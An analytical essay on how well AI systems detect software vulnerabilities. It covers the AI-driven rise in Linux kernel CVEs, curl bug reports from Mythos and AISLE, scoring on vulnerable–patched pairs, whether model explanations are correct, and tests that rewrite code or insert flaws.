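The number of known Linux kernel flaws rose sharply in 2026. According to TechSpot's *AI is finding thousands of bugs in Linux* (2026), the kernel had about 500 CVEs per release from version 6.9 to 6.19, about 1,000 from version 7.0, and more than 1,500 in version 7.2. The figures come from Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the kernel's stable releases. Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release* attributes the rise mainly to people searching existing code with AI, rather than to the kernel becoming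 less secure.

This supports the evidence from Mythos that AI tools can find real flaws that people missed for years. It also gives more reason to doubt the "safe" labels in older datasets, many of which include kernel code.

However, CVE counts are a poor measure of how good the tools are. The kernel's CVE team is "overly cautious" and assigns a number to any bug fix it identifies, according to a description that Meissner (2026) quotes in an email discussion of the surge. TechSpot says that most of the flaws are minor or affect obsolete code. Publication dates can also mislead. The team published 432 kernel CVEs in less than two days in July, but Kroah-Hartman (2026) explained in *Re: 432 Linux kernel CVEs* that they had waited for weeks because conferences and vacations had put him behind on reviews. He added that the number of flaws found by language models was still rising.

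Nobody knows how many flaws remain in the kernel's roughly 40 million lines of code, so a count of discoveries can't give a detection rate. The 1,500 CVEs in one release could be most of its flaws or a small fraction of them.

### An empty list for curl

The recent history of curl, a widely used program and library for transferring data, shows that guesses about the number of remaining flaws can be misleading. In May 2026, Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder and lead developer, reported in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* that Mythos had found only one vulnerability. The next month, a curl update fixed 18, one of them 25 years old, according to SecurityWeek.

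On August 24, Stenberg wrote that Mythos "can't find any more" and that OpenAI's Codex Security showed an empty list. Three vulnerabilities were waiting for the next release. AISLE, which sells an AI system for finding flaws, then ran its system on curl. By the next day, Stenberg was comparing 29 reports from AISLE with none from Mythos. Six of AISLE's reports led to CVEs in curl 8.22.0, released on September 2 (Fort, 2026, *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero*).

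Curl's developers rated all six as low severity, but they were real flaws in code that people were using. At least one was already there when the other systems found nothing, since curl's *CVE-2026-82208* (2026) advisory lists every version from 8.9.1 to 8.21.0 as affected.

A detection rate calculated on August 24 from all the flaws known at the time would have left out these six, so a system that had found every known flaw would have scored 100%. A system may report no flaws because none remain or because it can't find the ones that do.

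The six flaws are a sample of what AISLE could find after other people and systems had already searched the code, so they don't show that Mythos has a detection rate of zero either. Curl's developers had already fixed the flaws that Mythos found, so those could not count in its favor, and nobody tested whether AISLE would have found them. AISLE and the people running Mythos may also have used very different amounts of computing time. Fort, who works at AISLE and reported the six flaws, calls the result "six to zero", but a fair comparison would give each system the same version of the code and the same amount of computing time.

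The six CVEs don't give AISLE's precision either, because curl's developers hadn't assessed all 29 reports. Stenberg wrote in *Daniel's week* (5 September 2026) that they had paused their assessments a few days before the release and still had a long queue of reports, mostly from AISLE. They already knew that some of the queued reports described real vulnerabilities.

What counts as a vulnerability can also change. In November, Stenberg wrote in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the curl project was raising its threshold for low-severity flaws and would treat more of them as ordinary bugs. A report that led to a CVE in September might not lead to one in November, even if the model understood the code equally well.

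Soon after the September release, Stenberg (2026) announced in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* that version 8.23.0, due on October 14, would fix 22 more vulnerabilities. One was severe enough that the developers brought the release forward by a few weeks. It was only the third curl flaw since 2021 that they had rated high severity.

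## Telling flawed code from its repair, for the right reason

Finding a new flaw shows that a model can spot a real problem, but not that it would avoid flagging correct code. Vulnerable–patched pairs test both abilities, because the model judges each version separately and should flag only the vulnerable one. Some tests also check whether the model gives the right reason.

### Why pairs are a strict test

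The flawed and repaired versions of a function usually have the same name, come from the same project and share almost all their text, so most surface cues appear in both. A model that recognizes the function as one that had a CVE still has to work out whether the code is from before or after the fix.

*Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* describes a model that seems to have recognized a function without checking whether its flaw had been fixed. Claude Sonnet 5 judged the flawed and repaired versions of `kvm_ioctl_create_device`, a Linux kernel function, and flagged both, citing CVE-2019-6974. The paper counts the citation as wrong, but even the right CVE number would not have shown which version the model was reading.

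A model that has memorized a fix can still answer correctly without analyzing the code. For example, the repair for CVE-2024-41010 introduced a function called `tcx_miniq_inc`, and a model that had memorized the commit could label the patched code safe because it contains that name. Many repairs also add a check, so a model could learn that code with more checks tends to be safer. Getting both versions right is good evidence against simple recognition, but it doesn't prove that the model analyzed the code.

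Pairs also contain the labelling errors of the datasets they come from. If a security commit only changed the spacing in a function, the two versions are equally safe, and a model that says so is marked wrong on the pair.

### The arithmetic of pairs

For each pair, a model can flag only the vulnerable version, only the patched version, both, or neither. *Reva* (2026), which tests recent open models on PrimeVul, counts these four outcomes separately. The usual pair score, which *Retrieve, Reproduce, Reveal* calls pairwise accuracy, is the share of pairs in which the model gets both versions right by flagging only the vulnerable one.

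Suppose a model flags 80% of vulnerable versions and 70% of patched ones. Its accuracy is (80 + 30) / 2 = 55%. If its two answers for each pair are independent, the outcomes are:

| Outcome | Calculation | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 0.8 × 0.3 | 24% |
| Both flagged | 0.8 × 0.7 | 56% |
| Both passed | 0.2 × 0.3 | 6% |
| Both wrong | 0.2 × 0.7 | 14% |

A coin toss would get 25% of pairs right, so this model seems slightly worse than guessing. But a coin toss would also get both versions wrong in 25% of pairs, while the model does so in only 14%. The two shares are linked by a simple rule:

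share both right − share both wrong = detection rate − false-alarm rate

The rule works because when a model flags both versions of a pair, the pair adds equally to the detection rate and the false-alarm rate, so it cancels out of the difference between them. That difference is 10 points here, whether or not the answers are independent.

In practice the answers are rarely independent, because the two versions look similar. If this model gave both versions the same answer as often as its flagging rates allow, it would get both right in 10% of pairs and both wrong in none. If it gave them the same answer as seldom as possible, it would get both right in 30% of pairs and both wrong in 20%. This model's 55% accuracy is therefore compatible with a pair score anywhere from 10% to 30%. A pair score below 25% doesn't show that a model is guessing, unless we also know how often it gets both versions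 wrong.

F1 can be much more misleading. *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model* (2026) collects examples from earlier papers. In one of them, always answering "vulnerable" had the best F1 of any method, 0.67, but got no pairs right. LineVul had an F1 of 0.64 and got 2% of pairs right. On another benchmark, GPT-4o with a plain prompt had an F1 of about 0.66 and got 1% of pairs right.

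### What fine-tuned models learn from unrelated code

Huang and colleagues built a test called TrapEval to measure how much easier it is to detect vulnerabilities when the safe examples are not patches. They made two datasets from the same 24,747 vulnerable C and C++ functions. One adds 19,418 patched versions as safe examples, and the other adds 19,418 unrelated functions. Any difference in difficulty should therefore come from the safe examples.

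Huang and colleagues fine-tuned five open models on 90% of each dataset and tested them on the rest. They trained each model in two ways, once to give only a verdict and once to explain its reasoning first. They generated the training explanations with GPT-5.4, giving it the correct label, the CWE category and the commit message.

These are the false-alarm rates, in percent, for models that trained with unrelated functions as their safe examples:

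| Model | Verdict only, unrelated code | Verdict only, patched code | With reasoning, unrelated code | With reasoning, patched code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 22.8 | 94.4 | 26.7 | 59.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 21.7 | 94.4 | 25.5 | 60.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23.7 | 94.4 | 30.2 | 64.6 |
| DeepSeek-LLM-7B | 30.2 | 95.2 | 21.0 | 40.4 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 25.1 | 94.8 | 24.8 | 53.5 |

The models trained only on verdicts did fairly well on unrelated code but flagged nearly every patched function as vulnerable. They had learned to recognize the kind of function that gets a security fix, whether or not it had already been fixed.

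Some of this may be memorization. The same models found 80% to 85% of the vulnerable functions in the test with unrelated code, but 97% to 98% in the test with patches, even though both datasets contain the same vulnerable functions. A likely explanation is that the researchers split the two datasets separately, so some functions in the patch test had been in the training data for the other dataset. A patched function would then look almost exactly like one that the model had learned to classify as vulnerable.

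Training on pairs helped only a little. Models trained on pairs to output only a verdict still flagged 46% to 68% of patched functions as vulnerable, and were 55.6% to 58.3% accurate. Vulnerable functions make up 56% of the paired dataset, so a program that always answered "vulnerable" would do about as well. Wrong labels probably also lowered the scores, since much of the data comes from DiverseVul.

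Explicit reasoning greatly reduced false alarms on patches, as the table shows, but it also lowered the detection rate on the same test from 97–98% to 46–69%. The gap between the detection rate and the false-alarm rate grew only from 2–3 points to 3–6 points. Reasoning narrowed the gap for four of the five models trained on pairs. Most of the drop in false alarms therefore came from flagging less code overall, both flawed and patched. Huang and colleagues suggest that a model trained to explain itself calls code safe when it can't complete an argument that the code is vulnerable.

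Reasoning did make the models less sensitive to superficial changes in the code. The researchers rewrote the test code in seven ways that preserve its behavior, such as renaming parameters and adding comments or code that never runs. F1 fell by 3.9 to 7.2 points for the models trained only on verdicts, but mostly by no more than 1.1 points for the models trained to reason. But the reasoning models started with lower scores, and when Huang and colleagues examined these models' mistakes, they often found misread control flow and invented facts about library functions.

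### When the repaired version looks riskier

A model that flags both versions may still be more confident about the vulnerable one, a partial success that yes-or-no answers don't show. Bian, Li and colleagues (2026) checked for this in *Mitigating fix reversal*, using detectors that give each function a probability of being vulnerable. They tested four small, older code models (CodeBERT, UniXcoder, GraphCodeBERT and CodeT5) after fine-tuning them on PrimeVul.

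On 564 pairs, the detectors gave the vulnerable version the higher probability of a flaw only 42% to 46% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They rated the repaired version as riskier more often, which the researchers call fix reversal.

The main cause appears to be function length. In PrimeVul's training data, only 0.27% of the shortest functions are vulnerable, compared with 9.38% of the longest, so a detector can do well by flagging long functions. But fixes usually add code. The patched version was longer in 475 of the 564 pairs, so a detector that relies on length will tend to rate the patched version as more likely to be vulnerable than the original.

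Bian and colleagues showed how well ordinary scores can hide this problem. They ranked all the test functions by length alone. A random vulnerable function ranked above a random safe one 81.3% of the time, almost as often as with CodeBERT (83.6%). But on pairs, the length ranking was right only 13.6% of the time.

To test the explanation, the researchers took 133 pairs in which the fix had made the function longer. The four detectors ranked between 12% and 28% of these pairs correctly. They then added comments to the vulnerable versions until those were longer than the patched ones. The comments did not change how the programs behaved, so a reader who understood the code would have given the same answers as before, but the detectors now ranked 59% to 91% of the pairs correctly.

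When researchers added comments to make the two versions equally long, CodeBERT ranked 83% of pairs correctly, CodeT5 77%, GraphCodeBERT 56%, and UniXcoder 49%. The first two scores suggest that CodeBERT and CodeT5 had learned something about the fixes themselves. But the results depend on what the comments contained. CodeBERT scored 28% when they contained only hyphens, so the experiment doesn't show how much it had learned about the fixes.

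Including patched functions in the training data can reduce the problem. On BigVul, CodeBERT ranked 60.2% of pairs correctly when its training data included the patched versions of most vulnerable functions as safe examples, but 47.8% when the researchers removed those versions and retrained it. They also designed a training method that penalizes a detector for ranking a pair incorrectly and limits the influence of length. This method raised the share of PrimeVul pairs that CodeBERT ranked correctly from 41.9% to 59.4%, but lowered its F1 from 0.225 to 0.193, partly because CodeBERT could no longer rely as much on the link between length and vulnerability.

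These detectors are far smaller than current language models, and CodeBERT normally reads only the first 510 tokens of a function. We can't assume that a frontier model has the same bias toward long code. But the padding test would work on any model that gives a probability.

### Correct verdicts with the wrong cause

A model can label both the flawed and the repaired code correctly and still misunderstand the flaw, so some researchers also score its explanation. In *Beyond True or False*, Lu and colleagues tested ten models on 114 CVEs, each with a vulnerable and a patched version. The models also received related code, such as the functions that call the vulnerable function and the definitions of its data types. Each model judged every sample twice, once with no hint and once with the CWE category, and named the root cause of any flaw it reported.

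Lu and colleagues had GPT-5 write reference explanations by combining each CVE description with the fix and the developers' discussions. Two of the researchers worked out the causes of 100 flaws without seeing GPT-5's answers, and agreed with it every time. People resolved conflicting evidence about the other 14 flaws.

GPT-5 also acted as the judge, comparing each model's stated cause with the reference. It rejected explanations that named the wrong variable or check, left out an essential step, or were too general to apply to the code. To check the judge, the researchers compared 400 of its decisions, half matches and half mismatches, with their own. They labelled the first 40 together to settle their rules, and the other 360 independently. GPT-5 was wrong in 9% of the mismatches and 1.5% of the matches.

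GPT-5 judged that 725 of the 2,394 correct verdicts (30.3%) rested on wrong reasoning. If its error rates were the same here as in the sample of 400, the true share would be about 29%, so its errors can't explain the result. The judged share was 34.6% with no hint and 26.1% with the CWE category as a hint.

The models gave 4,560 answers, and only 52.5% of their verdicts were correct. At that accuracy, many of the correct answers must be lucky guesses, so we should expect wrong reasons behind them. The 30.3% figure therefore comes from models that could barely do the task, and a better model might have a much lower rate.

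Lu and colleagues counted a vulnerable sample as found only if the model both flagged it and gave the right cause. Without a hint, Llama 3.1 8B had flagged more than 80% of the vulnerable samples, but fewer than 10% counted as found under this rule. The rule lowered F1 for Grok-4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 from about 60–65% to between 29% and 50%.

The paired results were worse still, with each model reasoning soundly about both versions in fewer than 30% of pairs. This could come from trouble with the flaws, the repairs or both, so it doesn't show, as Lu and colleagues conclude, that a model that correctly identifies a flaw fails to understand its repair more than 70% of the time. For example, if a model explained 40% of the flaws correctly and got both versions right in 28% of pairs, it would have understood the repair in 70% of the cases where it understood the flaw.

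In a short exploratory test, the researchers also tried two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, which could look up other parts of the project. Claude Code had an F1 score of 78.5% and Codex 81.4%, counting a flaw as found only if the agent identified the right cause. The paper gives few details of this test, but judging by these scores, better models with access to more code seem to make fewer of these errors.

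### Checking an explanation against the code

A reference explanation takes a lot of work to produce, and nobody has one for a newly reported flaw. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* describes a tool called VERA that instead checks whether a model's explanation fits the code and is consistent with itself. VERA has the model fill in a form with four parts:

1. The pointers (references to memory) in the code and the operations on them.
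2. The state of each piece of memory, such as allocated or freed, after each step on each path through the code.
3. The kinds of weakness that these steps would cause.
4. The final verdict.

VERA then runs eight checks on the form. Most use fixed rules to look for problems such as a missing operation, a path that the model never declared, or a verdict that contradicts the earlier parts. Two rely on a language model, because rules can't easily detect an unsupported assumption or tell when two pointers refer to the same memory.

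The researchers tested VERA by adding errors to forms that models had completed. The rules caught every wrong change in a memory state and every contradictory verdict, but only 53% to 68% of errors in the list of pointers and operations. The check for unsupported assumptions often failed, so the researchers excluded both checks that rely on a language model from their main comparison.

They then applied VERA to the forms of six models, including Claude Sonnet 5. Errors were about as common in forms with correct verdicts as in forms with wrong ones, differing by at most 5 percentage points on any check. For example, 39% of the forms in each group had an error in the memory states. The errors also carried over from one version of a function to the other. In 32.3% of 777 results for pairs, the model failed exactly the same checks on both versions.

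This is weaker evidence of misunderstanding than the results of Lu and colleagues. VERA can mark a form as wrong for omitting an operation that has nothing to do with the flaw. About 60% of the forms failed the check for a consistent verdict, and some of these failures may reflect trouble with an unfamiliar form rather than with the code. VERA also has no record of the true cause of a flaw, so an explanation can pass every check and still name the wrong line.

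The verdicts give clearer evidence of a bias toward "vulnerable". Of the 1,468 functions that all six models judged, 103 were safe functions that every model flagged as vulnerable, and only 37 were vulnerable functions that every model missed.

Two security experts also read explanations written without the form for 64 use-after-free pairs. Claude Sonnet 5 cited outside knowledge, such as a CVE, in 44% of its answers, and 61% of those claims were wrong. According to the paper's abstract, about 60% of correct verdicts came with fabricated or unverifiable claims, but the table doesn't support this. The closest figure in the table is the 61%, which covers only Sonnet 5's claims from outside knowledge.

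### Small models and a flaw found by Mythos

In April 2026, a test by the security company AISLE showed how different a model can look when the test includes the patched version of the code. Anthropic had just announced that Mythos Preview had found CVE-2026-4747, a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system. The flawed function copies data from the network into a 128-byte piece of memory without checking that the data fits. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort, AISLE's founder and chief scientist, reports giving eight small or inexpensive models this function and a description of what it does. All eight found the flaw. Fort argued that much cheaper models could do a lot of Mythos's analysis.

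A reader, Chase Brower, then gave one of these models the patched function, and it still reported a vulnerability. Fort responded by running six of the models three times on each version. The models flagged the vulnerable version in all 18 runs, but correctly judged the patched version safe in only 6 of 18. Only GPT-OSS-120b was right in all six of its runs.

The most common argument against the patched code was that the length of the data could be negative and so get past the new check. FreeBSD declares this length as an unsigned number, which can't be negative, but the declaration is in another file. Even without that file, the models could have rejected the argument, because in this comparison C converts a negative number into a very large one, which the check would catch.

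All six models date from 2025, before the flaw became public, so their false alarms can't come from having memorized the CVE or the fix. Fort suggests that the prompt encouraged the models to look for vulnerabilities, which may also have helped them find the flaw. The test covers only one flaw, so it can't show how often these models would make the same mistake on other code.

The usual objection to AISLE's argument is that isolating the function is most of the task. FreeBSD's kernel has about 7.5 million lines of code, and Mythos had to find the right part of it. Fort accepted that the test gave the models the relevant function and sometimes hints, and described the results as an upper bound on how they would perform in a search without that help. AISLE also benefits commercially if customers believe that the system matters more than the model, because its own system can use many different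 models.

Fort, in *System Over Model*, answered the objection with a simple scanner that reads whole files. The scanner asks a model to describe the file and, in a separate request, to look for flaws. The model then reviews each reported flaw several times, using the results of text searches in the rest of the project, and decides in a final request whether to keep it. Fort ran the scanner on the 1,653-line file that contains the FreeBSD flaw, before and after the fix, again with six models and three runs each.

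These are the numbers of correct runs in the two tests:

| Model | Function alone, vulnerable | Function alone, patched | Whole file, vulnerable | Whole file, patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Codestral 2508 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | not tested | not tested |
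| Kimi K2 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | not tested | not tested |
| DeepSeek R1 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | not tested | not tested |
| GPT-5.4 nano | not tested | not tested | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | not tested | not tested | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| GPT-5.4 | not tested | not tested | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Total | 18 of 18 | 6 of 18 | 13 of 18 | 17 of 18 |

The scanner seems to have made the models more careful but also to have led to some missed detections. The comparison is limited because the two columns for patched code measure different things. When a model saw the function alone, any claim that it was vulnerable counted as a mistake. In the whole-file test, only a report of CVE-2026-4747 counted as one, so a model could raise other false alarms and still get full marks. Three of the four models that did badly on the patched function, Codestral, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek R1, were also missing from the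 whole-file test.

Fort then scanned the entire FreeBSD kernel with GPT-5.4 nano. Hundreds of reports passed the scanner's own review, and AISLE examined the 30 to 40 highest-ranked ones with the help of coding assistants. Some were real bugs, and a FreeBSD developer confirmed at least one. This shows that a small model can find real flaws without being told where to look, if people or stronger tools sort the results. But when Fort tried the scanner on 15 flaws that AISLE had found in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, it reliably detected only a handful.

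### Newer models on pairs

More recent models still give both versions the same answer most of the time. The 64 use-after-free pairs in *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* come from SVEN, an older public dataset. The paper gives each model's accuracy, its false-alarm rate and the share of pairs in which it flagged both versions. The other figures in this table follow from those by the arithmetic above, and are approximate because of rounding:

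| Model | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Both flagged | Both right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 69% | 49% | 44% | 25% | 5% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 56% | 38% | 33% | 23% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 64% | 46% | 42% | 22% | 4% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 66% | 74% | 58% | 8% | 16% |

The paper's text says that models flagged both versions in up to 80% of pairs, but its table shows no more than 58%.

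GPT-5.5 was right on both versions in about a quarter of the pairs (about 16), as often as guessing by coin toss would be, but it was wrong on both in only about three. The difference between 16 and three is too large to be chance, so GPT-5.5 detected something that distinguishes the two versions. The same is true of GPT-5.6-sol and Sonnet 5. Gemma, a much smaller model, was wrong on both versions more often than right.

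But these models rarely named the right kind of flaw. GPT-5.5 flagged 69% of the vulnerable functions as vulnerable but identified a use-after-free in only 16% of them. It therefore judged both versions correctly and named the correct category in at most 16% of pairs. The models received only short extracts of code, which may not have shown where the program freed the memory.

*SBVUL* (2026) reports better results for a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. In its method, models identify the individual statements that cause a vulnerability and then confirm or reject them. Opus 5.5 got the most pairs right, 73 of 200 (36.5%). At a high effort setting, the method flagged 94% of vulnerable functions and 54% of patched ones. Given that 40-point gap, both verdicts must have been right in at least 40% of pairs, so the 36.5% presumably comes from a stricter standard or a different setting.

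The gap was only about 20 points for GPT-5.5, but the two studies used different code and methods, which may explain part of the larger gap for Opus 5.5. The remaining errors are mostly false alarms. Every model that *SBVUL* tested confirmed flawed statements in between 23% and 61% of the patched functions.

The highest pair score in the survey in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model* came from a system of cooperating agents, which got 64% of 435 PrimeVul pairs right. The system first writes down what the code is supposed to do, then checks the code against that description. No single model in the survey scored nearly as high when given only the function.

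## Rewritten code and inserted vulnerabilities

Researchers can make their own test code in addition to using historical records. They can rewrite code that has a known flaw, without changing its behavior, to see whether a model's answer depends on how the code is written. They can also insert a new flaw into working code, creating a vulnerability that no CVE record or fix commit describes.

### Same behavior, different words

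These two pieces of C do the same thing:

```
int total = 0;
for (int i = 0; i < n; i++) {
    total += prices[i];
}
```

```
int sum = 0;
int k = 0;
while (k < n) {
    sum += prices[k];
    k++;
}
```

Both add up the first `n` prices, so a model that judges code by what it does should give them the same verdict. Researchers can run this check without knowing the right verdict, because they only compare the model's two answers. That makes it useful for datasets like BigVul, where many labels are wrong. Software engineers call this metamorphic testing. *Metamorphic Testing of Deep Code Models* (Asgari, de Koning and colleagues, 2025) reviews 45 papers that apply it to models for code.

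Programs that rewrite code automatically often make mistakes. Suppose the loop above skipped some prices using `continue`, which jumps to the next round. The `for` loop would still add 1 to `i`, but the `while` loop would jump past `k++` and never finish.

Hort, Vidziunas and Moonen (2025), in *Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators*, found that such mistakes are common. They took 39 supposedly harmless rewrites from code shared by four publications and checked up to 20 rewritten functions by hand for each. They found that 23 of the rewrites had changed the behavior of at least one function. A test built on these rewrites would penalize a model for noticing a real change in behavior.

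No general procedure can decide whether two programs always behave the same way, so researchers often run the original and rewritten code on sample inputs and compare the results. *Auto-SPT* (Hooda, Christodorescu and colleagues, 2025) uses unit tests for this. Unit tests are a weak check for security work because many vulnerabilities show up only on unusual inputs that ordinary tests leave out.

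A rewrite can also preserve behavior but produce code that nobody would write. Hooda and colleagues had a language model invent 20 kinds of rewrite for Python, with names such as "Modular State Threading with Generator Chaining". They tested the rewritten programs on a version of CodeBERT trained to judge whether two programs do the same thing, which scores each pair from 0 (the same) to 1 (different). Their combined rewrites scored 0.947 on average, compared with 0.243 for rewrites from earlier work. A model that fails on strange code may still understand ordinary code, so Asgari and colleagues want researchers to measure how natural rewritten code looks.

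Even very mild rewrites can change a weak model's verdict. Hort and colleagues applied the 16 rewrites that had passed their check to the Devign test set, then tested two small models fine-tuned on Devign. The verdict changed in 49% of cases, about as often as two unrelated verdicts would differ, since nearly half of Devign's functions are labelled "vulnerable". Nearly two-thirds of the rewritten functions differed from the originals only in spacing, comments or code that never runs.

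### Four rewrites of PrimeVul

Li, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Pre-trained Language Models for Vulnerability Detection*, tested fine-tuned models on PrimeVul code with four kinds of rewrite:

- reversing an `if` condition and swapping its two branches
- splitting a compound condition into separate branches
- converting one kind of loop into another
- turning a comparison around, so that `a < b` becomes `b > a`

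Making one change at a time produced 48,182 rewritten functions from 23,144 originals. Swapping branches lowered average performance by 15.8%, and splitting conditions lowered it by 1.3%. The other two rewrites had effects in between.

When Li and colleagues replaced every variable, parameter and text string with a placeholder such as `VAR0`, the models' balanced accuracy (the average of the detection rate and the share of safe code labelled safe) fell by only about 1%. It should have fallen much further if the models had been matching stored text word for word. The models raised fewer false alarms and missed more flaws, so the original names had made them more likely to answer "vulnerable". The performance of the deliberately contaminated models in *RustMizan* fell far more on altered code, although the tests aren't directly comparable.

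The large drop from swapping branches is harder to interpret. Li and colleagues suggest that the swap separates related lines with unrelated code. The swap may also move the flawed lines into or out of the model's input, since most of the smaller models process only about the first 512 tokens. In 27% of PrimeVul's 5,480 pairs, the vulnerable and patched versions are identical when cut to that length. Some of the drop could therefore come from this input limit.

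One of the small models, UniXcoder, lost only 0.1% on average across the four rewrites. But on the original code it flagged 28% of the safe functions, and only 8% of the functions it flagged were vulnerable. Function length also seemed to mislead some detectors, including UniXcoder, in tests by Bian and colleagues. The four rewrites change a function's length very little, so a detector that relies on length could pass this test easily. The reasoning models in TrapEval were also fairly stable under rewording but poor at distinguishing flawed code from its repaired version.

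Stable results on rewritten code are evidence against word-for-word matching, but a model could still be recognizing a familiar flaw. A model that remembers CVE-2024-41010, for example, might recognize the kernel code from the functions it calls, even if someone has rewritten every loop and condition.

### Steady accuracy, changed answers

*LLMxCPG* (Lekssays, Mouhcine and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector designed to ignore irrelevant wording. It uses two fine-tuned language models. The first writes queries that the static analyzer Joern uses to extract the lines that might matter to a vulnerability. The second checks only those lines for a vulnerability.

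The researchers tried four rewrites: renaming the parameters, adding code that never runs, moving the function's body into a separate function, and removing comments. They used three test sets. FormAI consists of C programs written by language models and labelled by a formal verification tool. The PrimeVul sample has 40 vulnerable and 40 safe functions, and the SVEN samples come from real security fixes. These are the results in percent:

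| Test set | Version of the code | Accuracy | Detection rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FormAI | Original | 81.5 | 80.5 | 81.0 |
| FormAI | Parameters renamed | 81.5 | 80.5 | 81.0 |
| FormAI | Unused code added | 80.7 | 80.0 | 80.0 |
| FormAI | Body moved | 83.6 | 80.0 | 85.1 |
| PrimeVul | Original | 72.5 | 45.0 | 100.0 |
| PrimeVul | Parameters renamed | 73.8 | 47.5 | 100.0 |
| PrimeVul | Unused code added | 66.5 | 32.5 | 100.0 |
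| PrimeVul | Body moved | 67.5 | 67.5 | 67.5 |
| SVEN | Original | 60.2 | 95.3 | 55.9 |
| SVEN | Parameters renamed | 55.5 | 69.8 | 54.9 |
| SVEN | Unused code added | 62.2 | 62.8 | 62.8 |
| SVEN | Body moved | 62.2 | 86.8 | 58.6 |

Removing comments made no difference, but it couldn't have, because the extraction step drops comments anyway.

Lekssays and colleagues call the system robust. That fits the FormAI results, but on real code the system's answers changed much more than its accuracy did. When the researchers moved the function's body on PrimeVul, accuracy fell by only five points. But the detection rate and precision imply that the system found 27 of the 40 flaws instead of 18 and raised 13 false alarms instead of none, so at least 22 of its 80 answers must have changed. On SVEN, adding unused code cut the detection rate from 95% to 63%, yet accuracy rose slightly because the system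 also raised far fewer false alarms.

A rewording test should count how many individual answers change, as Hort and colleagues did, because a model can make different mistakes while its accuracy stays the same.

### An early test of chat models

SecLLMHolmes was one of the first tests of how rewriting code affects chat models. Ullah, Han and colleagues (2023) ran it on eight models, including GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2, in *LLMs Cannot Reliably Identify and Reason About Security Vulnerabilities (Yet?)*. The test has 48 short handwritten programs, flawed and patched versions of code from 15 real CVEs, and 150 rewritten programs. Some rewrites make trivial changes, such as new names or extra spaces. Others add something misleading, such as a name that suggests the code is safe.

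According to the paper, such changes led PaLM 2 to answer wrongly in 26% of cases and GPT-4 in 17%. Both models are long out of date, so these figures are not evidence about current systems. But the detailed results show two problems with this kind of test.

The first is random variation. Trivial changes to the code turned 12 of GPT-4's 84 answers from right to wrong when the prompt asked for step-by-step analysis, but none with the simplest prompt or the best of the prompts that included worked examples. GPT-4 also gave inconsistent answers to unchanged code, even at the setting meant to minimize randomness. With one prompt, it judged the same flawed program correctly in eight of ten runs. Some of the wrong answers that Ullah and colleagues attribute to the code changes could therefore have occurred without them.

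The second problem is that a model can be stable because it always gives the same answer. With the simplest prompt, none of the trivial changes turned a right answer from Code Llama 34B into a wrong one. But when the researchers gave it two vulnerable–patched pairs ten times each, it labeled both versions in each pair vulnerable every time.

When a flawed function had a name that suggested safety, Code Llama's answer changed from right to wrong in 9 of 12 cases, while GPT-4's changed in none with the same prompt. This is clear evidence that a surface cue influenced Code Llama, because the name had no effect on what the code did.

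### Patching real and artificial flaws

Inserting a flaw avoids some of the labelling errors in historical datasets, since the researchers know what they changed. The flaw is also new, so no advisory describes it. However, it may not resemble the mistakes that programmers make, and the code around it may still have been in the model's training data.

*Evaluating LLMs for One-Shot Patching of Real and Artificial Vulnerabilities* (Garg, Khan and colleagues, 2025) compares 15 real flaws from Java projects with 41 artificial ones. Each real flaw has tests that fail on the flawed code and pass on the repaired code. The artificial flaws came from an earlier study, in which a small language model altered the repaired code. Only about 4% of the thousands of candidates from that study failed the same tests in the same way as the real flaws.

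Each of 14 models got one flawed function and one attempt to repair it. A patch counted if it compiled and passed the tests. At least one model patched 8 of the 15 real flaws (53%), but only 10 of the 41 artificial ones (24%). Every model had a higher success rate on the real flaws:

| Model | Real flaws patched | Artificial flaws patched |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 7 of 15 | 7 of 41 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 6 of 15 | 8 of 41 |
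| GPT-4 | 6 of 15 | 3 of 41 |
| GPT-4o | 5 of 15 | 2 of 41 |

Garg and colleagues conclude that the models struggle to go beyond vulnerability patterns they have seen before. In one of their examples, a flaw in how a library encrypted data (CVE-2013-5960), all 14 models wrote the same two-line change as the official fix. The models may have memorized the fix, but both lines follow standard advice on encryption, so a model could also have written them without having seen it.

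A simpler explanation for the overall gap is that the artificial flaws are unevenly distributed, with 23 of the 41 being variants of just three real flaws. No model patched those three or any of their variants. Fixing one of the three, CVE-2017-5662, also required a newer version of a library, which a model couldn't install by editing the function it received. Among the remaining flaws, the models patched 8 of 12 real ones (67%) and 10 of 18 artificial ones (56%), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

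Memory could also have helped with the artificial flaws, because the study made them by altering repaired code that was already public. A model that had memorized the official fix could have restored it. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the models relied on memory for the real flaws.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

People can insert more realistic flaws than an automatic process can, but it takes much more work. DARPA, the US military's research agency, used flaws inserted by people in its AI Cyber Challenge, which ran from 2023 to 2025. Teams had to build systems that find and patch vulnerabilities without human help. According to *ATLANTIS* (2025), a paper by the winning team, the competition had $29.5 million in prizes and began with 42 entrants. Seven teams reached the final, which ended in August 2025.

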